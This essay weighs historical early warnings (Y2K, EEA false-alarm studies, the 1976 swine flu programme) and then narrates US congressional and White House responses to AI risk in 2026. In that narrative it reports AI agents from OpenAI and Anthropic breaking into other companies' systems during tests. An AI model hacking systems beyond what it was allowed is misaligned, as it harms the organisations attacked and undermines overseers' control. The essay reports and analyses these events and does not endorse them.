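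The Y2K fault was real, and it caused failures in some systems that engineers had missed. A hospital computer in Sheffield, for instance, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Successful repairs should have produced a quiet New Year. But Italy and South Korea, which had prepared much less, also had few serious problems. They may have depended less on old software, or benefited from repairs that suppliers had made for everyone. Still, their experience suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary.

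Y2K also had an advantage that AI lacks. Everyone knew the date of the danger, and engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see what would happen.

### How many warnings were false alarms?

These cases do not show how often early warnings are right, because asbestos, lead and CFCs are famous for being dangerous. The same problem affects the best-known collection of such histories, the European Environment Agency's two *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* reports. The first, published in 2001, covered 14 cases of hazards that governments had been slow to address. One of its twelve lessons was to avoid "paralysis by analysis" when there are reasonable grounds for concern. Its editors invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms but found none strong enough to include. According to edie, they left some possibilities, including Y2K, for later.

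For the second report, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the editors chose cases with advice from the agency's scientific committee and an academy of environmental health scientists. They asked people who had already studied each case to write about it. These writers know the subject well but may have spent years arguing that the danger was real.

The second report did examine false alarms. Hansen and Tickner looked for cases that someone had called overregulation and found 88, mostly in four works critical of health scares. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence had shown, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. The count first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.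 The table gives the totals from their full list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

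The 88 cases are accusations by critics, not a sample of all precautionary rules, so the count of four false alarms shows only that many of the accusations were weak. It does not support the conclusion that precaution is "nearly always beneficial", which was drawn in an announcement on PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk. The count also depends on the 32 undecided cases. If regulators had acted in half of them and those risks proved imaginary, there would be 20 false alarms instead of 4.

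Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study counted some risks as real without evidence that they had harmed anyone. For example, the study treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The Scientific Alliance, a critic of precautionary regulation, complained in a piece on Cambridge Network that the study does not count a scare as a false alarm unless regulators act on it. This objection is fair, because the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led some British parents not to vaccinate their children, although the government never restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

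A less selective list contained many more false alarms. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes the sociologist Allan Mazur's review of 31 public warnings about health and technology from 1948 to 1971. Mazur judged 18 of them valid and 13 mistaken, a false alarm rate of 42%. Even at that rate, acting on a typical warning would be justified if the harm was fifty times the cost of prevention, unless there was likely to be plenty of notice. The rate is little help in estimating the odds of an AI catastrophe, which resembles none of the 31 cases.

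Mazur also found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. Heavy press coverage made no difference. These findings could give an official reason to weigh published tests of AI models more heavily than vivid scenarios. But Rachel Carson was a writer outside any research institution when she warned about the pesticide DDT in 1962, so this rule would have counted against one of the most important warnings of the period.

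The most damaging of the four genuine false alarms shows how hard it can be to judge when to wait for more evidence. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 flu, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the rate was higher among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme and later faced more than 4,100 lawsuits.

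One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until clearer signs of an epidemic appeared. This would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues reportedly rejected the idea during a break in the meeting because they thought people would die while the vaccine was being distributed. They had some reason to worry, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had been given before the main outbreaks. Hansen and Tickner think Ford's decision was not obviously wrong given what scientists knew at the time.

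Governments could prepare for AI in a similar way by giving a regulator the staff and legal power to halt dangerous models before any exist. Preparing would cost far less than stopping development now. As with the vaccine, this preparation would work only if the regulator could act faster than the danger spread.

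## Do warnings and incidents lead to action? The United States in 2026

A government that waits for clearer signs of danger assumes that it will respond when they appear. Writers on AI risk disagreed about this assumption long before anyone could test it. The first serious test came in the United States in 2026, when AI systems broke into other organisations' computers and the heads of the companies that built those systems asked the federal government for rules.

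### Two predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there would be "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to mind it. People look at one another to judge whether there is an emergency, and since everyone is trying to look calm, they conclude that there isn't one.

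Yudkowsky pointed out that although smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows it, so people can leave without feeling foolish. He expected no event to create such common knowledge about AI. Some leading researchers had said they would believe human-level AI was near when they could see how to build it with existing tools, or when their own work stopped feeling difficult. Yudkowsky thought these signs would come too late to be useful. Even inventors can be surprised by their own progress. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew two years later.

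The philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, had already argued that forecasters tend to make the opposite mistake by assuming that people will sleepwalk into disasters, when in practice people often work hard to prevent them. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and Y2K.

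Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. People also confuse the warning "there will be a disaster unless we act" with the prediction "there will be a disaster". The prediction may even do more good, because listeners who hear only the warning can assume that someone will act. The prediction turns out to be wrong if it frightens them into preventing the disaster.

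According to Schubert, people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster when:

- it arrives too fast for them to react
- they cannot tell whether it will happen, as before the 2008 financial crisis
- they can see it coming but have more immediate concerns, as with climate change
- they are in conflict, as in 1914, or each can leave the effort to others
- the problem is technically harder than they first thought.

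Readers replied by citing disasters that people failed to prevent, such as the First World War and the sinking of the *Titanic*. One pointed out that only a representative sample of past warnings could show which mistake is more common, and nobody has one. Schubert claimed only that the bias is a reason to be somewhat less worried, and cautioned against letting it reduce efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

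Matthew Barnett, who also disputed Yudkowsky's account of the Bank of Japan, predicted in November 2023 that AI rules would grow stricter as AI became more capable. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, Britain was hosting a summit on AI safety and Congress had held hearings, all before AI had done much harm. Barnett expected progress to take years and happen in public view, giving people time to notice the dangers and consult experts. He saw a 60% to 90% chance that, before 2035, American safety rules would include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He worried more that governments would rush into badly designed rules than that they would do nothing.

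A 2022 exchange came closer to what later happened. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagined a future in which an AI system hacks a large computer cluster and the public forgets it within days, as it might an oil spill. Schubert replied that people already understand oil spills, so one spill does not make them fear a series of worse ones. He expected harm from a new, poorly understood and rapidly improving technology to frighten them much more.

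### When events change policy

Political scientists have studied when frightening events lead to new laws. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. Officials and the public learn about them at almost the same time, and officials then find it hard to keep the subject off the agenda.

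In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued about oil spill legislation for more than a decade before it passed a major law in August 1990. In Birkland's study, hurricanes led to much less new policy, partly because few organised groups were pressing for any. An event is more likely to produce a law if someone is ready to use it to push for one.

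John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government, describes three conditions for government action. Officials must see something as a problem, someone must have a workable proposal ready, and elections, the public mood and organised interests must make the political conditions favourable. Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a moment when all three conditions are met. The window usually closes quickly, because attention moves elsewhere or because officials feel they have already dealt with the problem.

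Almost any failure to pass a law fits this scheme in hindsight, because an analyst can always say that one of the three was missing. The scheme is more useful for identifying what was missing and then checking whether a law follows once that has changed.

### From incidents to bills

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Anthropic also reported that its AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In early September, several current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that they feared the companies' products could threaten human survival. By mid-September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who leads the developer xAI, were calling for more government oversight (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*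 (2026)).

By Birkland's standard, the hacking incidents were fairly weak focusing events. They were sudden and new, but they left no wreckage to film and were alarming mainly for what stronger systems might do. Still, people remembered them for longer than the few days Hobbhahn had imagined. About two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into it. He and Democrat Richard Blumenthal then told congressional leaders that such incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

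Members of Congress already had several bills, and the warnings led to more. The table draws on Solender, Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026), and two 2026 Roll Call articles, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* and *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
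|---|---|
| Representatives Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Senators Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
| Representatives Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
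| Senator Kennedy (Republican) | Require a kill switch |
| Senator Sanders (independent) | Ban superintelligence |
| Senators Warner and Schatz (Democrats) | Create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and access to new models at least 45 days before release |

The most likely route to a law in 2026 was a set of talks in the Senate. The main negotiators were John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators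 were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch law and did not want to override state laws if the federal standard was too weak. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar had both said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

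### The president and the Speaker

President Trump led the opposition to new rules. On 14 September he wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "hoax" and compared it to his impeachments. He added that the government already had great power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Speaker Mike Johnson, who wanted companies to regulate themselves, said the industry's fears of human extinction were overstated. The House was about to recess for six weeks, until after the election. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026), but he did not.

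Senate Republicans were more divided. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, said he saw no solution ready for a vote. Thom Tillis, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write its own rules first, some of which Congress could later make law. Hawley called for mandatory testing before release. Several senators said the party did not discuss AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September.

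### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks later, Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with the heads of leading technology companies, including Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Trump and the executives then signed a voluntary accord that Trump called "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Its four layers of safeguards include internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026)). The companies also promised to work to prevent their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

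The accord makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and mentions that Congress might eventually turn the steps into law. A reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves. "Because they're outstanding people," he replied. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

An independent auditor who can question a company is better than a promise to be careful. But the accord is "morally binding", so no court or agency can penalise a company for ignoring the auditor's findings. The accord could also make a law less likely, because Kingdon found that officials tend to move on once they feel they have dealt with a problem.

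On the same day, Democratic Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. Cruz objected. He said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for independent judges and a federal standard that dealt with the "patchwork" of state laws.

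The Senate was unlikely to pass a bill without debate when the bill did not yet have a number. But the request got Cruz to explain his opposition in public, which many opponents never had to do. His preference for judges may also have influenced Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which left a federal judge to decide whether to halt a model.

Cantwell published her own framework a week after the accord. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set safety standards, and require continuous testing by the government and outside groups. But it did not include bill text, and an aide said later discussions would settle how to enforce it (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

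### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. AI quickly became an issue in Chris Van Hollen's challenge to Chuck Schumer for the party's Senate leadership. In a letter his office released on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for a plan for AI regulation that would be ready on "day one". He suggested outside evaluation of models and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves without human instruction.

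Van Hollen responded within days. His plan would require independent evaluation of the leading companies, make them liable for the risks they create and set up a joint committee of Congress (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

The warnings from inside the companies also became more serious. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

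Schumer had already led one attempt to write AI policy. As majority leader in 2023, he held off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call this a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. In 2024, his bipartisan working group recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it. Public hearings might not have changed that, but they would have made it easier for voters to see who had failed to act on the plan.

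Other members of Congress want new bodies to speed up action on AI. Two Democrats and a Republican are starting a House caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A caucus is an informal group with no power to approve bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. That committee had sole charge of nuclear legislation, so it could act without the jurisdictional disputes that have slowed AI bills. But critics came to see it as a promoter of the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

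By early December, Congress had still not passed a federal law on catastrophic AI risk. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will have to start again.

### Why was there no law?

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* on 16 September that the chance to act before the midterms was almost gone. Congressional leaders set much of their own timetable, and Johnson could have kept the House in session, although writing a complicated law in two weeks would have been difficult. Democratic Senator Brian Schatz said the Senate should return before the election if AI caused a catastrophe. The recess is therefore better evidence of how urgent leaders thought the problem was than of whether they could have acted.

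Disagreement about the facts explains more. If Trump and Johnson sincerely thought the danger of extinction was imaginary or exaggerated, they would have opposed strict rules whatever their incentives. Trump could also have dismissed the risk of an AI takeover while accepting, without contradiction, that AI agents might hack into computers, which would explain why he signed the accord. But disagreement about the facts doesn't explain the failure in the Senate, where Cruz and Klobuchar both wanted a law on catastrophic risk and still could not agree on one.

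Their disagreement was partly ideological. Cruz distrusts federal agencies and wants one national rulebook, while Cantwell wants federal testing and is willing to keep state laws. Cruz and the Trump administration had already favoured overriding state AI laws for two years, and had argued that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. But views on AI regulation do not divide neatly by party. Hawley wants compulsory testing, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke alongside Sanders at a conference on controlling AI.

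Democrats may also have had a strategic reason to wait. Suppose a Democratic senator valued a weak law in 2026 at 4 units and a strong law in 2027 at 10. If only one could pass, waiting would be better if the strong law had more than a 40% chance of passing. If the weak law also overrode state laws worth 2 units, the threshold would fall to 20%. This calculation ignores any harm AI might do during the delay.

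Even after their victory, Democrats may struggle to find the votes to pass legislation. Hickenlooper wrote that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need at least eleven Republican senators and two-thirds of the House. Democrats who expected the election to remove the main obstacle were probably too optimistic.

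The evidence that party advantage mattered is stronger for the period after the election than for the period before it. After the election, Hickenlooper argued that a select committee on AI would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". A politician can want both safety and credit for it, but a party that hopes to be the one voters trust on an issue has less reason to work on it with the other party. Before the election, Klobuchar was still negotiating with Cruz, which is hard to explain if Democrats simply wanted Republicans to fail.

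The role of money is harder to judge. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Yet in September 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asking for the oversight that Trump opposed. Donors may have wanted lighter rules than their companies requested in public, but Trump had opposed such oversight before the donations. Republican Representative Thomas Massie thinks Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". The episode is consistent with this view, but it would probably have looked much the same without the donations.

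Pressure from voters was too weak to prevent inaction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump and Johnson opposed binding rules anyway, seven weeks before an election. This supports the earlier conclusion that many people want AI rules but few decide their vote on them. After the election, politicians seemed to think voters cared more about AI. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The question combined two very different issues, but senators competing for colleagues' votes may still act on the result.

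The accord also protected officials from blame. It made the companies responsible for safety, and because no bill came to a full vote, few members of Congress had to take a position that an opponent could quote after a disaster. This doesn't prove that anyone planned it, and Trump openly took responsibility by presenting himself as the guardrail.

The president's opposition and the dispute over federal power therefore explain most of the failure in September. Weak incentives help explain why neither side had to resolve that dispute. In Kingdon's terms, many officials saw a problem, but they had too many competing proposals and no president willing to sign a strong one.

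### What Congress did in 2008 and 2020

Congress has acted much faster in other emergencies. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, seven weeks before a presidential election. President Bush's administration asked for $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The House rejected the first bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the American stock market fell by about 7% that day. Four days later the House passed a revised version by 263 to 171, and Bush signed it that afternoon.

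In 2020, an election year, the Senate passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion by 96 votes to none, two weeks after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic. Republicans held the presidency and the Senate, and Democrats controlled the House. So fast action is possible even with an election approaching and a divided government.

Both emergencies differed from the AI incidents in ways that made action easier. The harm was already happening, and members of Congress could see it in share prices or death counts. Economists had warned about risky mortgages before 2008, and public health experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, but those warnings had not led to action on this scale. Both presidents also wanted Congress to act. The emergency laws mainly handed out money, which is easier to agree on than restrictions. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main law to regulate banks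 after the 2008 crisis, did not become law until July 2010.

Gun control is a closer comparison, because it restricts people and divides the parties. Even a terrible focusing event does not guarantee a gun law. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, a bill to expand background checks failed in the Senate. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A month later President Biden signed the first major federal gun safety law in decades, although it was modest.

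Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". If he is right, the incidents of 2026 were too mild to make Congress pass a law. That is troubling if the first AI incident serious enough to get it to act is also too serious to recover from.

### Which prediction fared better?

Barnett and Schubert were right that people would not ignore AI. Insiders and company heads spoke out, three states passed laws, and members of Congress from both parties wrote bills. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails. Schubert was also right, contrary to Hobbhahn, that people would take AI hacking more seriously than an oil spill.

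Barnett's confidence in federal rules now looks less justified. He called Biden's executive order a clear sign that society would take the problem seriously, but Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. The state laws that followed mostly require disclosure. None makes developers run the kind of deception tests Barnett described, though Cantwell's framework might lead to such tests. His forecast runs until 2035, so it could still prove correct. But if the danger comes within a few years, as many people warning Congress believe, the forecast could come true too late to help.

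Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the argument. After the break-ins and the warnings from insiders, the president could still call the danger of an AI takeover a hoax. But the lack of a federal law neither proves nor refutes Yudkowsky's claim, which was about recognising that human-level AI is near.

His explanation also fits Washington less well than his prediction does. The students in the smoky room stayed quiet because everyone else looked calm. In September 2026, senators and company heads were saying publicly that they were alarmed, and they no longer had much reason to fear looking foolish. They still disagreed about who should be able to stop a dangerous model and whether states should keep their own laws, and a warning can't settle that kind of disagreement.

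Several of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking also applied. Officials disagreed about whether the disaster would happen, voters cared more about the economy, and many politicians feared that China would gain if the United States acted alone. His general optimism therefore offers little reassurance here. But the conditions are so broad that most failures to act would meet at least one, so they are more useful for explaining a failure afterwards than for predicting it.

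The new Congress will be a better test. If it passes a binding law in 2027 without a worse incident, the main obstacle was probably political, and Barnett's view will look stronger. If it passes one only after AI has killed people, Warner will have been right about what Congress needs before it acts. Legislators would then have to decide within weeks who tests models and who can halt them, and could easily write the hasty, badly designed rules that Barnett feared. They could reduce that risk by settling those questions now, even if they do not yet have the votes for a law.
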